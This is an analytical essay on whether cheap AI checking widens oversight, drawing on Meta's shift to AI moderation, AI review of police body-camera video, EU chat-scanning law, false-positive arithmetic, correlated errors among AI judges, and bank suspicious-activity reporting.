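Meta (2026) announced the larger change in March and planned to introduce the new systems over several years, wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods. In early tests, the systems found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details that no review team had caught. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60 per cent lower. One system detected that an account had been stolen from the combination of a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile,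 each of which would have looked harmless to a person.

This is real expansion, if Meta's figures are right, but its size is unclear. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, or about 436,000 a day. The 5,000 attempts are a different kind of scam, but they equal only about one per cent of that daily figure. Meta also said that the new systems work in the languages of 98 per cent of people online, compared with "around 80 languages" before. Those figures are in different units, and 80 of the largest languages would already reach most people online, so the gain is probably large in languages but smaller in people.

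Meta promised savings in the same announcement. It said that its Community Standards were not changing and that it would rely less on outside vendors. These include Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police.

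In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and that the company wanted them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies the figure to staff, but it refers to tasks. If the remaining 10% are the hardest cases, they will take much more than 10% of the original hours.

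The Financial Times's sources expected Meta's move to AI moderation to save billions of dollars a year, and said that Meta was doing it mainly to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied that cost was the motive and pointed to quality. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports Meta's claim that, in its tests since March, language models had made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and found 10 per cent more violations. Some employees said that the models still hid or removed harmless posts, and that Meta was expanding their use too quickly and without good enough measures of performance. Meta rejected this criticism.

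Meta's accounts fit the informants' explanation but cannot confirm it. In the second quarter of 2026 its costs rose by 55 per cent to $42 billion, including $1.18 billion in severance pay, according to Xinhua's *Meta reports higher Q2 revenue, lower net income* (2026). It expected capital expenditures of $130 billion to $145 billion for the year. A saving of, say, $3 billion on moderation would cover about 2 per cent of that. So Meta was not cutting its overall spending. If the informants are right, it was moving money from moderation to something it valued more, much as the finance director would.

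The cuts affected contractors first. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a university newsletter on misinformation, reported in July that more than a thousand people in Dublin could lose their jobs, 720 of them at a contractor that moderates content and trains AI. Meta was also cutting about 8,000 of its own employees worldwide as part of its broader push into AI, so automated moderation did not cause all of the job losses.

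*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes Meta employees who told the Guardian in November that moderation now depended on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. The employees also said that the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that it had become harder for users to get a wrong decision corrected. If they are right, some of the languages Meta added in March may have gained a check that works badly.

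Meta replied that everyone was subject to the same rules and could appeal. It also said that its "latest tests" showed 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and 10 per cent more violations found. It had given the Financial Times the same numbers five months earlier. They are averages across Meta's own tests, so results could be much worse in particular languages or kinds of speech.

The only outside count in the Guardian's account comes from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times as many per month. But these numbers are tiny for a company with billions of users, and a group like this tends to record more cases as more people hear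 of it.

### Wider in some ways, narrower in others

In January 2025, Meta mainly reduced the number of rules it applied to a post before anyone complained about it, rather than the share of posts it checked. Its software went on searching for terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, so the typical post presumably still got some kind of check.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Probably little change, since Meta still searched for severe violations | Wider, with many more languages |
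| Frequency | No clear change | Slightly higher, with repeat sweeps for material that earlier systems had missed |
| Number of criteria | Fewer, because Meta dropped some rules and stopped searching for violations of others | Community Standards unchanged in March, with a new test for covert ads in October |
| Range of targets and purposes | Little change | Wider, including the websites that ads lead to |
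| Human labour | Reviewers' time partly moved to likelier violations | Much lower, especially among contractors |

The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta introduced a language model to look for harmless-seeming ads that lead people to child abuse material on other websites. Meta also began to examine more closely where ads lead and to run AI sweeps for material it had missed. The Indian government had sent the company a notice about such ads in July, so public pressure may explain this expansion better than the price of AI does.

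Meta widened its monitoring in 2026 while cutting the human labour behind it. That rules out the simplest version of the savings view, in which an institution does the same amount of checking for less money. It fits an elasticity between zero and one, where an institution checks more but still spends less. Nobody outside Meta can calculate the actual elasticity, because the company does not publish how many checks it makes or what they cost.

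It is also unclear whether lower cost caused the expansion. Meta says the new systems find things its reviewers could not, which would be a reason to use them even at the same price. A platform that kept its human reviewers would make a useful comparison. TikTok is a poor candidate because in July 2026 it announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in moderation and related safety work, as it too adopted new technology.

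In 2025 Meta stopped searching for minor violations because its systems made too many mistakes, and it now says that language models make fewer. If mistakes were the real obstacle, it could resume the search at a lower cost than before. But in March 2026 it announced no such plan and kept its focus on severe violations. This suggests that Meta did not much want the extra checks, as the savings view would predict.

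### Tax audits and Medicare audits

Meta's management can move money from moderators to data centres whenever it likes. In a public agency, the legislature or the finance ministry controls any savings, and can cut the agency's budget by more than the technology has saved.

Something like this happened at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that the IRS had audited 0.9 per cent of individual tax returns for 2010 but only 0.25 per cent of those for 2019. IRS officials mainly blamed staff losses after budget cuts.

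Automation affected which taxpayers escaped audits. Audit rates fell most for people with high incomes, whose returns usually need experienced staff. Audits of people with low incomes were more automated, so the agency could continue more of them after losing auditors. An institution that loses staff may keep the checks that are cheapest to run, even if others would find more unpaid tax.

In the first half of 2025 the IRS lost about another quarter of its workforce as the Trump administration cut the civil service. The full effect on audit coverage will take years to appear, because the agency generally has three years from the filing date to audit a return. The cuts in the 2010s and in 2025 were political decisions, not responses to cheaper audits. The earlier cuts show that automation did not make up for the lost staff, but neither round shows how the IRS would respond to cheaper audits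 if its budget stayed the same.

Medicare's auditors had the opposite experience in 2025, when their agency planned its large expansion under the same administration. Medicare audits and tax audits both recover money for the government, but that did not protect the IRS. An agency can keep its savings for more checks only if the people who set its budget want those checks.

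## The view that law and politics set the scope

On the third view, cheap software makes more checking possible, but laws, budgets and the resistance of the people being checked usually determine who gets checked. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration cut the staff who audit taxpayers, but it also set out to audit every Medicare Advantage plan. The price of software explains little of the difference between the two decisions.

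Almost anything a public body does can count as politics, so this view is hard to test unless another factor stays fixed. Useful cases include those where checking became cheap for many institutions at once and they responded differently, as with police body cameras, and those where the law changed but the price did not, as with the European rules on scanning private messages.

### Video that nobody watches

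US police departments began buying body cameras in large numbers around 2015. According to ProPublica, national and local authorities promoted them as a way to build trust after police killings such as that of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. The video could show what had happened when someone got hurt, and supervisors could review it to find officers who were likely to cause harm later.

Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, says in *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams* that supervisors have reviewed little body-camera video because reviewing an hour of it properly takes at least an hour. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* quotes a Pennsylvania police chief whose mandatory spot checks cover about 1 per cent of stored video. Michael White of Arizona State University gives a looser figure, "often under 5%", in Arnold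 Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras*. The video that supervisors do watch is probably unrepresentative because, as Adams points out, a busy sergeant who has to pick five videos a week will avoid a six-hour standoff.

Truleo, a Chicago company, has sold software since 2021 that can review all of a police department's body-camera footage. The software transcribes the audio, grades the officer's words but not tone of voice in each encounter, and alerts supervisors to possible problems. Alameda, California, paid $36,000 a year, and Aurora, Colorado, paid $250,000. Researchers later used 124,443 Aurora videos in a trial, so even if the contract covered only those videos, the city paid at most about $2 for each. That would pay for less than two and a half minutes of a person's time at the $50 an hour Bankston and Soltani counted for an FBI agent.

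By 2024, about 30 of the roughly 18,000 state and local police agencies had bought Truleo's software. If price decided adoption, many more should have bought it. Most agencies are tiny, the product was new, and other companies sell similar tools. But just over a thousand agencies, about 6 per cent, have more than 100 officers. Even if all of Truleo's customers were in this group, the company would have reached less than 3 per cent of it.

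### Does the review change anything?

A department might sensibly ignore software that does no good. Adams, McLean and Alpert's *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two randomised trials of Truleo, in Aurora and in Richland County, South Carolina. The researchers preregistered both trials, recording their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

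In the trials, researchers randomly assigned 220 officers in Aurora and 180 in Richland County to one of three groups. The control group got no feedback, officers in the second group could look up their own scores, and officers in the third heard their results from a supervisor. The two main outcomes were unprofessional encounters, in which the officer used insults, threats or profanity, and highly professional ones, in which the officer avoided such language and explained what was about to happen, for example before frisking someone.

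Unprofessional encounters fell significantly in Aurora, and highly professional ones became more common in Richland County. The paper calls these findings "mixed but positive" because each department improved on a different measure, and it attributes the difference to the departments' circumstances. Aurora was under a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to reform, after Colorado's attorney general found a pattern of racially biased policing, while Richland County had no outside overseer. That explanation is plausible, but any two departments differ in many ways, and the trials could not randomise which department was under a consent decree.

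The percentages come from the researchers' preliminary summary, which the Denver Post described in *Unprofessionalism Down when Colo. Police Used AI Bodycam Review* (2024). In Aurora, unprofessional incidents fell by 48 per cent among officers who reviewed themselves and by 67 per cent among those who heard from a supervisor. In Richland County, highly professional behaviour rose by 82 per cent. The Aurora figures compare officers with their own earlier rates, and the summary does not include the control group's change. If the control group also improved, the software's effect was smaller than these figures.

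Another problem is that Truleo's software both coached officers and scored them. Officers got points for professionalism when they used more than 25 words to explain something, and some told the researchers that they were deliberately following those rules, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). An officer's score can therefore rise without any other change in how the officer treats people, though a driver may well prefer a recited explanation to none.

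A trial in Arizona also measured outcomes, such as use of force, that are harder for officers to improve by talking more. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports on six months in two police departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande. Officers with Truleo had more highly professional encounters than the control group, but not significantly more. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for the number of outcomes tested. The original plan, in Arnold Ventures' *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body-Worn Camera Review Technology*, included the state police as a third agency.

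The review probably makes officers speak more politely or explain themselves more, and it may reduce force. That would give a chief who wanted more oversight a decent reason to buy it. These results cannot explain why some cities gave it up, because all three of the best-known cases happened before any of the results came out.

### Three departments that stopped

Vallejo, California, hired Truleo in 2021 under a reforming police chief, Shawny Williams. Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023) traces what followed through emails and other records. The police union voted overwhelmingly that it had no confidence in Williams. In January 2022 its lawyers sent a grievance and a demand to stop, objecting that the city had not consulted the union. By late October the software had flagged incidents that no supervisor had reviewed. Truleo reminded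 the deputy chief, Jason Ta, who promised to check them soon. Within a week he became interim chief, and a month later he cancelled the contract.

A Truleo employee claimed in private messages that Ta did this because the software had begun to expose bad behaviour. The company had just lost a customer, so this account deserves some suspicion. The union had also tried to stop the city from bringing in an interim police auditor, again because the city had not consulted it properly, which suggests that the union's objection went beyond the software.

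Seattle's police had used Truleo on a trial basis since 2021 and renewed for two years, at $400,000, on 15 January 2023. After the press reported on it, the president of the officers' union, Mike Solan, accused the department of spying, and the union complained to the city's labour board. The department cancelled on 7 February. Carter, in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*, reports that the department cited labour concerns and an apparent lack of interest from the city council. Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023) reports that a police official gave the reaction to the press coverage as the reason.

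Two weeks before the cancellation, a body camera recorded the union's vice-president laughing on the phone about the death of Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old whom another officer had hit with his car. When the recording became public, the co-chair of a police oversight commission called the timing of the cancellation suspicious. MIT Technology Review says Truleo had flagged the incident. Carter reports that a police employee found the call months later while going through audio for an investigation. Neither account shows that the people who cancelled the contract knew about the recording.

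Art Acevedo, the interim chief who introduced Truleo's software in Aurora, had once advised the company but said he had given up his stake before joining the department. City attorneys told the council in March 2023 that the software would help Aurora comply with its consent decree sooner. Acevedo left in January 2024, and in March the city chose not to renew the contract. A spokesman cited problems with the accuracy of the transcripts. The trial results reached the press five months later.

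### Who can refuse

These cases might suggest that institutions expand their monitoring of outsiders and subordinates more readily than of themselves. Aurora looks like a good example. *Aurora Police Announce Full Launch of Real Time Information Center* (Aurora Police Department, November 2025) describes a new centre that combines city cameras, licence plate readers and six drones that can cover the whole city. Residents and businesses can add their own camera feeds. About 20 months after Aurora stopped using software to review its officers, it was monitoring the public with far more technology than before.

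*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* argues that police have increasingly used body cameras to investigate the public rather than to hold officers to account. It also argues that AI review of the footage is unlikely to reach its potential while the police alone control the video.

The theory that institutions readily monitor everyone below the top works better if it is about who can refuse monitoring. Patrol officers are subordinates too, and if rank were enough, chiefs would have been reviewing their officers' video for years. Unlike drivers passing a plate reader, officers have a union, a contract and the power to make a chief's job miserable. Workers without that power are often monitored more closely. Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, told MIT Technology Review that his employers on Wall Street had monitored all of his email for 20 years.

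Officers can also refuse parts of monitoring. Philadelphia's police policy forbids supervisors to discipline officers on the basis of spot checks of video. The union pushed for this rule, according to the former head of the city's civilian oversight body. Software could review all of the video there, and the rule would still apply. ProPublica also reports Tassone as saying that most of his customers will not publish what the software finds, because of pressure from both unions and management. This is better evidence that institutions avoid scrutiny of themselves than the cancellations are, since here the chiefs were on the same side as the officers.

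There are less political explanations for the three decisions, and the facts support them unevenly.

| | Vallejo | Seattle | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | No sign that it mattered | Council first refused to pay, then set aside $250,000 that police did not use | $250,000 for one year |
| Accuracy | Officers and union complained of errors | Department saw enough promise to renew | City cited faulty transcripts |
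| Labour law | Union grievance | Union complaint to labour board | No sign that it mattered |
| Change of chief | Cancelled a month after the change | No sign that it mattered | Lapsed two months after the chief left |

Price is a weak explanation for what happened in Seattle. The council set aside the $250,000 in November 2023, after the cancellation, and by September 2024 the department had not returned to Truleo. Price could matter more elsewhere than it seems to, because police departments must buy software from the small part of their budget that isn't spent on staff. In one department that Adams studied, staff took up 96 per cent of the budget, and a tool for drafting reports would have cost about 11 per cent of the rest.

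Inaccuracy may be the real reason Aurora stopped using the software. A wrong transcript can get an officer into trouble for something he never said, so even a modest error rate would be a fair reason to stop. But software that is too unreliable to judge an officer can still help choose which videos a person should watch. In a study of New York police video, AI models distinguished low-level encounters from stops that legally require reasonable suspicion with about 72 to 91 per cent accuracy. The researchers recommend using such tools to put the likeliest problems first, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research.

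Labour law explains much of what happened in Seattle and Vallejo, but its effect is hard to separate from that of officers' power. A duty to bargain gives officers one way to refuse, though it also leaves room for agreement. Solan told NPR that he did not oppose Truleo in itself and wanted to negotiate over its use. Tassone blames both failures on chiefs who did not sit down with their unions first. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but in July 2023 he could name no other customer that had cancelled. These three cases are well known because they went wrong, and most of Truleo's customers seem to have kept it.

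The stronger evidence for the political view comes from who introduced the software. In Paterson, New Jersey, it arrived after officers shot and killed Najee Seabrooks during a mental health crisis and the state's attorney general took over the police department. Aurora adopted it while under a consent decree. The New York research came out of a lawsuit over stop-and-frisk searches, as *The Study* explains. In all three places, pressure from outside the police came before the AI review. Other departments, such as Alameda's, adopted Truleo because their chiefs wanted it, so outside pressure helps but isn't necessary.

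People with no union to represent them, such as drivers and pedestrians, sometimes win too, when a politician takes their side. Seattle opened a police camera centre in April 2025, with 62 cameras in three areas and a promise to evaluate them. The previous mayor and council voted to expand to three more neighbourhoods before the evaluation was finished (City of Seattle, 2026). After the 2026 World Cup, the new mayor, Katie Wilson, turned off the cameras around the stadiums and halted the expansion, over the objections of the councillor in charge of public safety (Seattle City Council, *Public Safety Chair Kettle urges Mayor to reconsider post-FIFA community safety camera*). Meta's users may have benefited similarly from a change in the political mood when the company narrowed its searches in 2025.

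Reviewing officers also means listening to the people they talk to. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed Aurora's contract for that reason, according to Denver7's *ACLU Colorado opposes AI review of Aurora PD body camera video*. Its Washington state branch also had privacy concerns about Seattle's use of Truleo, but found the cancellation troubling. In a survey by Adams and colleagues, people on the left mostly wanted police to use AI to hold officers to account, while people on the right wanted it for fighting crime. A city's choice of whom to monitor may therefore depend on who won the last election.

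### When the law takes cheap monitoring away

Legislatures and courts can also block monitoring that an institution wants and can easily afford. The GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, does this through purpose limitation, which allows an organisation to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and prohibits later uses that are incompatible with them.

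Suppose a shop films its entrance to deter thieves. Software could use the same video to work out, at almost no cost, how long each employee spends outside smoking. Under the GDPR, already having the recordings does not entitle the shop to do this. Unless it has the employees' valid consent or a specific law permits the new use, the shop has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The GDPR requires it to consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards. The cost of the analysis is not on that list. However, "compatible" is open to interpretation, and a shop that expects no inspection may not check whether the new use is allowed.

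In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court limited a cheap kind of monitoring. Investigators of a series of robberies had used a court order, which required less evidence than a warrant, to obtain 127 days of records showing which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining at least seven days of such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment, for which the police generally need a warrant.

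Chief Justice Roberts described phone tracking as "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient" compared with older methods, and counted this as a reason for legal protection. The Court did not forbid the tracking or adopt anything as precise as Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule. A detective can still get a month of someone's movements for very little money, but she must first persuade a judge that there is probable cause. Cheaper software does not loosen that requirement, which limits how many people she can track.

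The recent EU dispute over private messages comes closer to an experiment. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, so messaging companies that voluntarily scanned for child sexual abuse material relied on a temporary exemption. In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected a proposal to extend the exemption, by 311 votes to 228, and it expired on 3 April, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Parliament had been willing to accept a shorter, narrower extension but could not agree on one with the national governments.

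Scanning a photo cost the same on 4 April as it had the day before, so if companies stopped scanning, the law was the reason. EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, a statement from the largest group in the European Parliament, claimed that companies were legally barred from scanning and that as many as 55,000 reports of abuse went missing every day. That would be 20 million a year, about as many as the main US clearing house for such reports received from the whole world in 2024, so the figure is probably much too high for the EU alone. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026) is more cautious about the legal position, saying only that scanning lacked a specific framework. Without figures from the companies, we can't tell how much scanning stopped.

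The exemption returned in July because of a voting rule. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading* (2026) records that 314 members voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejecting it. A rejection at that stage needs a majority of all 720 members, including those who are absent, so it fell 47 votes short. Rejection would have left the same scanning without its exemption. The Parliament then added an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. The governments accepted this on 23 July, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) confirms, and the exemption now runs until 3 April 2028.

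Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that the sixth round of negotiations over a permanent law, in late September, ended without agreement on scanning private chats. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) uses a leaked German diplomatic cable from 18 November to describe the positions. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, in which adults approach children to abuse them. Some others want to allow searches only for known images. The Parliament agrees with that limit, but would also restrict searches to specific users and require advance approval. The negotiators have scheduled another round for 8 December.

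These options need different kinds of software. A company can find known images very cheaply by comparing hashes, but it needs a classifier to find new images and a program that can interpret a conversation to detect grooming. Better AI mostly lowers the cost of the last two, which the Parliament wants to rule out. Its condition that searches target specific users would also reduce coverage from potentially every unencrypted message on a service to the messages of a few suspects, whatever the software costs.

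The negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well, although the Commission's 2022 proposal included them. There is also a technical obstacle. A company cannot read these messages on its own servers, so it would have to put scanning software on every user's phone. In a 2021 paper, security researchers argued that this would amount to bulk interception.

Falling costs still played a part. When monitoring on this scale was expensive, the expense protected privacy, as Justice Alito described in the GPS case, and nobody needed a ruling or an exemption. Once it became affordable, some people wanted to use it and others wanted to stop them. Even if the scope of monitoring stays the same after the price falls, the lower price may have mattered, because it may have prompted the law that now keeps the scope from changing.

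## The view that wider coverage is not wider oversight

On the fourth view, an institution that is legally free to check everything with cheap software, and does so, may still not oversee much more than it did before. Software can read a million files overnight, but people have to decide which of its flags are right and what to do about them, and the institution has no more people to do this than before. Vallejo's police department had this problem on a small scale when its software flagged incidents that no supervisor reviewed.

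The view is more useful as a claim about results than as a claim about human attention, which would be true by definition. The claim is that the number of violations an institution finds and deals with grows much more slowly than the number of cases its software checks.

### Where the bottleneck moves

Hill divides what people loosely call judgement into four functions. Prediction means estimating what is true or will happen. Evaluation means comparing a case with a criterion. Organisational judgement means deciding which facts and reasons matter and what to conclude from them. Authorisation means deciding whether those grounds are strong enough for the organisation to act on, and requires someone with authority to commit the organisation.

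If a $40,000 payment has one signature but the company's rules require two, software can predict how likely the payment is to be fraudulent and check it against the rule. Somebody then has to judge whether the missing signature matters, since the second signatory may have been on holiday when a machine broke down and the repair firm wanted its money in advance. If the payment looks fraudulent, a director has to authorise suspending an employee or calling the police.

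AI has made prediction and evaluation much cheaper. Hill argues that judgement and authorisation need not get cheaper at the same rate, so they can come to limit what a company does with its checks.

Good evidence can be scarce too. If the record of a payment omits that the buyer's brother owns the supplier, more checks of that record will not reveal it. Software will also apply a badly chosen rule to every case, and it produces scores, flags and disagreements that somebody has to read.

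Hill adds that a threshold can shift power inside an organisation without changing the organisation chart. If the company's software sends the director only payments that are at least 80 per cent likely to be fraudulent, she will never see one at 79 per cent, although she is still officially responsible for it.

Hill offers arguments but no data, and does not assume that people judge better than machines. Hill expects a lot of human work to disappear where criteria are stable and mistakes are easy to measure. For instance, software could block the second payment when a supplier sends the same invoice twice. The fourth view is therefore most plausible where the facts are open to dispute and a mistake would hurt someone.

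### A million files

A hypothetical institution has a million files, of which 1 per cent (10,000) break a rule. Its reviewers used to read a random sample of 10,000 files a year and find about 100 violations. It then buys software that reads every file, catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the compliant files.

The software flags 9,500 violations. It also flags 2 per cent of the 990,000 acceptable files, which makes 19,800 false positives. The reviewers therefore get 29,300 flags. Only 32 per cent of these are right, despite the low error rate, because there are 99 acceptable files for every violation.

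| | Files people read | Violations they find | Flags they leave unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no software | 10,000 | 100 | – |
| Software, with every flag reviewed | 29,300 | 9,500 | 0 |
| Software, with the old number of reviews | 10,000 | about 3,200 | 19,300 |

If the institution reviews every flag, human work nearly triples, assuming that a flag takes as long to review as a file from the old sample. If it keeps the same staff and they review the flags in no particular order, they find about 3,200 violations and leave two-thirds of the flags unread, including about 6,300 that mark real violations.

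In this last case, coverage has gone up a hundredfold and violations found have gone up 32-fold, but the amount of human reading has not changed. Whether the software looks like a success or a sham depends on which of these measures is used.

Better software would help most by reducing false positives. With 10,000 reviews a year, flagging every violation instead of 95 per cent would raise the number found only from about 3,200 to 3,400, while halving the false positives would raise it to 4,900. Staff could review every flag only if the software flagged about 0.05 per cent of acceptable files instead of 2 per cent.

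If the institution skipped the review and acted on every flag automatically, as platforms do with many posts, 19,800 of its 29,300 actions would be mistakes. If a quarter of the people it wronged appealed, the reviewers would have 4,950 appeals to read, half of their capacity, not counting any appeals from real violators.

An institution may not act on a violation even after confirming it. Suppose each case needs a hearing and the institution can hold 300 a year. Before it widened its monitoring, it had 100 cases a year and could hear them all. Now it has 3,200 and can hear fewer than one in ten, so it acts on only three times as many violations as before, though it can choose the 300 worst.

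### Why a second machine opinion helps less than it should

One way to reduce false positives is to buy a second program and review a file only when both flag it. If the two programs make independent mistakes, both will wrongly flag 0.04 per cent of acceptable files (2 per cent of 2 per cent), leaving about 400 false positives instead of 19,800. Both would also flag about 9,000 of the violations, and the staff could easily review all 9,400 flagged files.

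In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how independent AI judges are of one another. Nine models from seven developers each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority.

The models tended to be wrong about the same pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes: n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For Kohli's panel of nine, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. The result can never exceed 1/r, so no number of such judges would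 equal 2.6 independent votes.

If the nine models had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72 per cent of the time, and the best single model did almost as well. In two tests on other sets of sentences, the best single model beat the panel. When all nine models gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges.

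Errors were almost as correlated between models from different developers as between models from the same one, so buying from several developers did little to reduce shared errors. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so "wrong" sometimes only means unpopular. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. Those nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and later panels have done somewhat better or about the same. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges, all models with downloadable weights, were worth about 3.5 votes.

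A panel can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed each of its members. Adding a model from a new developer helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

If the institution's two programs are as correlated as Kohli's judges, the chance that both wrongly flag an acceptable file is 0.02² + 0.39 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.8 per cent, which produces about 8,000 false positives. With about 9,200 real violations, the staff would get about 17,200 flags, just over half of them correct. This is an improvement on the 29,300 flags from one program, but still far more than the staff can read, and it includes 20 times as many false positives as independent programs would produce.

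### Banks that cry wolf

Money-laundering controls are the best-documented case of machine-assisted checking that produces more output than people can use. Banks in the United States monitor their customers' payments and send suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, an office of the Treasury. Police and tax investigators can search the reports.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models why a bank might report too much. In the model, monitoring gives the bank a signal that a payment is either more or less suspicious. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides from that how hard to investigate. The bank pays a fine if investigators prove that a payment it did not report was laundering, but there is no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

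The bank therefore compares the cost of filing a report with the expected fine for not filing one. Suppose an ordinary-looking payment has a one in 10,000 chance of being laundering, the government would uncover one in ten laundering cases without a report, and the fine is $5 million. The expected fine is then $50. If a report takes $100 of staff time, the bank doesn't report ordinary-looking payments. If software can draft the report for $10, the bank should report them too. Because the bank would then be reporting every payment, investigators would learn no more from its reports than if it filed none.

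The bank starts to report everything when the fine exceeds c/(βI), where c is the cost of a report, β is the chance that an ordinary-looking payment is laundering, and I is the chance that the government uncovers the laundering without a report. With the numbers above, this threshold is $10 million when a report costs $100 and $1 million when it costs $10. So if reports become ten times cheaper, a fine that used to work well can lead the bank to file a flood of useless reports, even though the law has not changed.

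AI could also improve the reports by making monitoring more accurate. This would raise the limit, since fewer launderers' payments would look ordinary and β would be smaller. Cheaper monitoring does not affect the limit, because the bank monitors every payment whether or not it over-reports. AI's effect on report quality therefore depends on whether it does more to make the bank's monitoring accurate or to speed up its paperwork.

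Takáts wrote before any of this software existed and blamed fines. FinCEN's fines for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These figures fit the model, but prosecutors' priorities also changed after the September 2001 attacks, and fewer money-laundering prosecutions don't prove that the reports had become useless.

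Evidence from Italy also counts against the theory. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections, using uninspected banks to account for other changes. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure from a regulator can apparently make banks search more carefully, as well as file more reports out of caution.

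### How many reports does anyone use?

American institutions filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in the 2022 financial year and 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is an increase of only 12 per cent in three years, during which AI became much cheaper. If cheap software were already causing the surge in reports that Takáts's model allows for, the number should have risen faster. Banks may have been slow to adopt the software, or they may have checked many more payments without reporting many more, but the number of reports doesn't show which.

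Nobody seems to know how many of these reports are read. Sources told BuzzFeed News for a 2020 investigation that most never were. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) complained that law enforcement agencies gave FinCEN limited data on how they used the reports, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*.

Better figures exist for currency transaction reports, which banks must file whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), institutions filed about 167 million of these in ten years, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's search portal. The number filed each year rose by about 62 per cent between 2002 and 2023, but two possible causes of the rise are unrelated to cheap software. Congress and the Treasury have deliberately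 required more kinds of institution to file over the decades, and inflation may have added to the volume because the Treasury has not adjusted the $10,000 threshold since setting it in 1972. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have removed at least 90 per cent of the reports in every year since 2014.

The FBI's figures for suspicious activity reports give a similar impression. About 20,000 of the reports from 2025, or 0.4 per cent, named subjects of five FBI investigative programmes. That share understates the reports' value, because other agencies also use them and a report may become useful years later.

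Some investigators evidently find the reports useful. The IRS's criminal investigators searched FinCEN's data in 94 per cent of their cases in 2025, but only 11.7 per cent of the investigations they opened had started from a report. This suggests that investigators mostly consult the reports once they already have a suspect. The reports can be valuable for this purpose even if most are never read, so a low reading rate is not conclusive evidence of waste. But this differs from what the word "monitoring" suggests, which is that someone notices a suspicious payment and looks into it. The data also includes the names of millions of customers who may have done nothing wrong.

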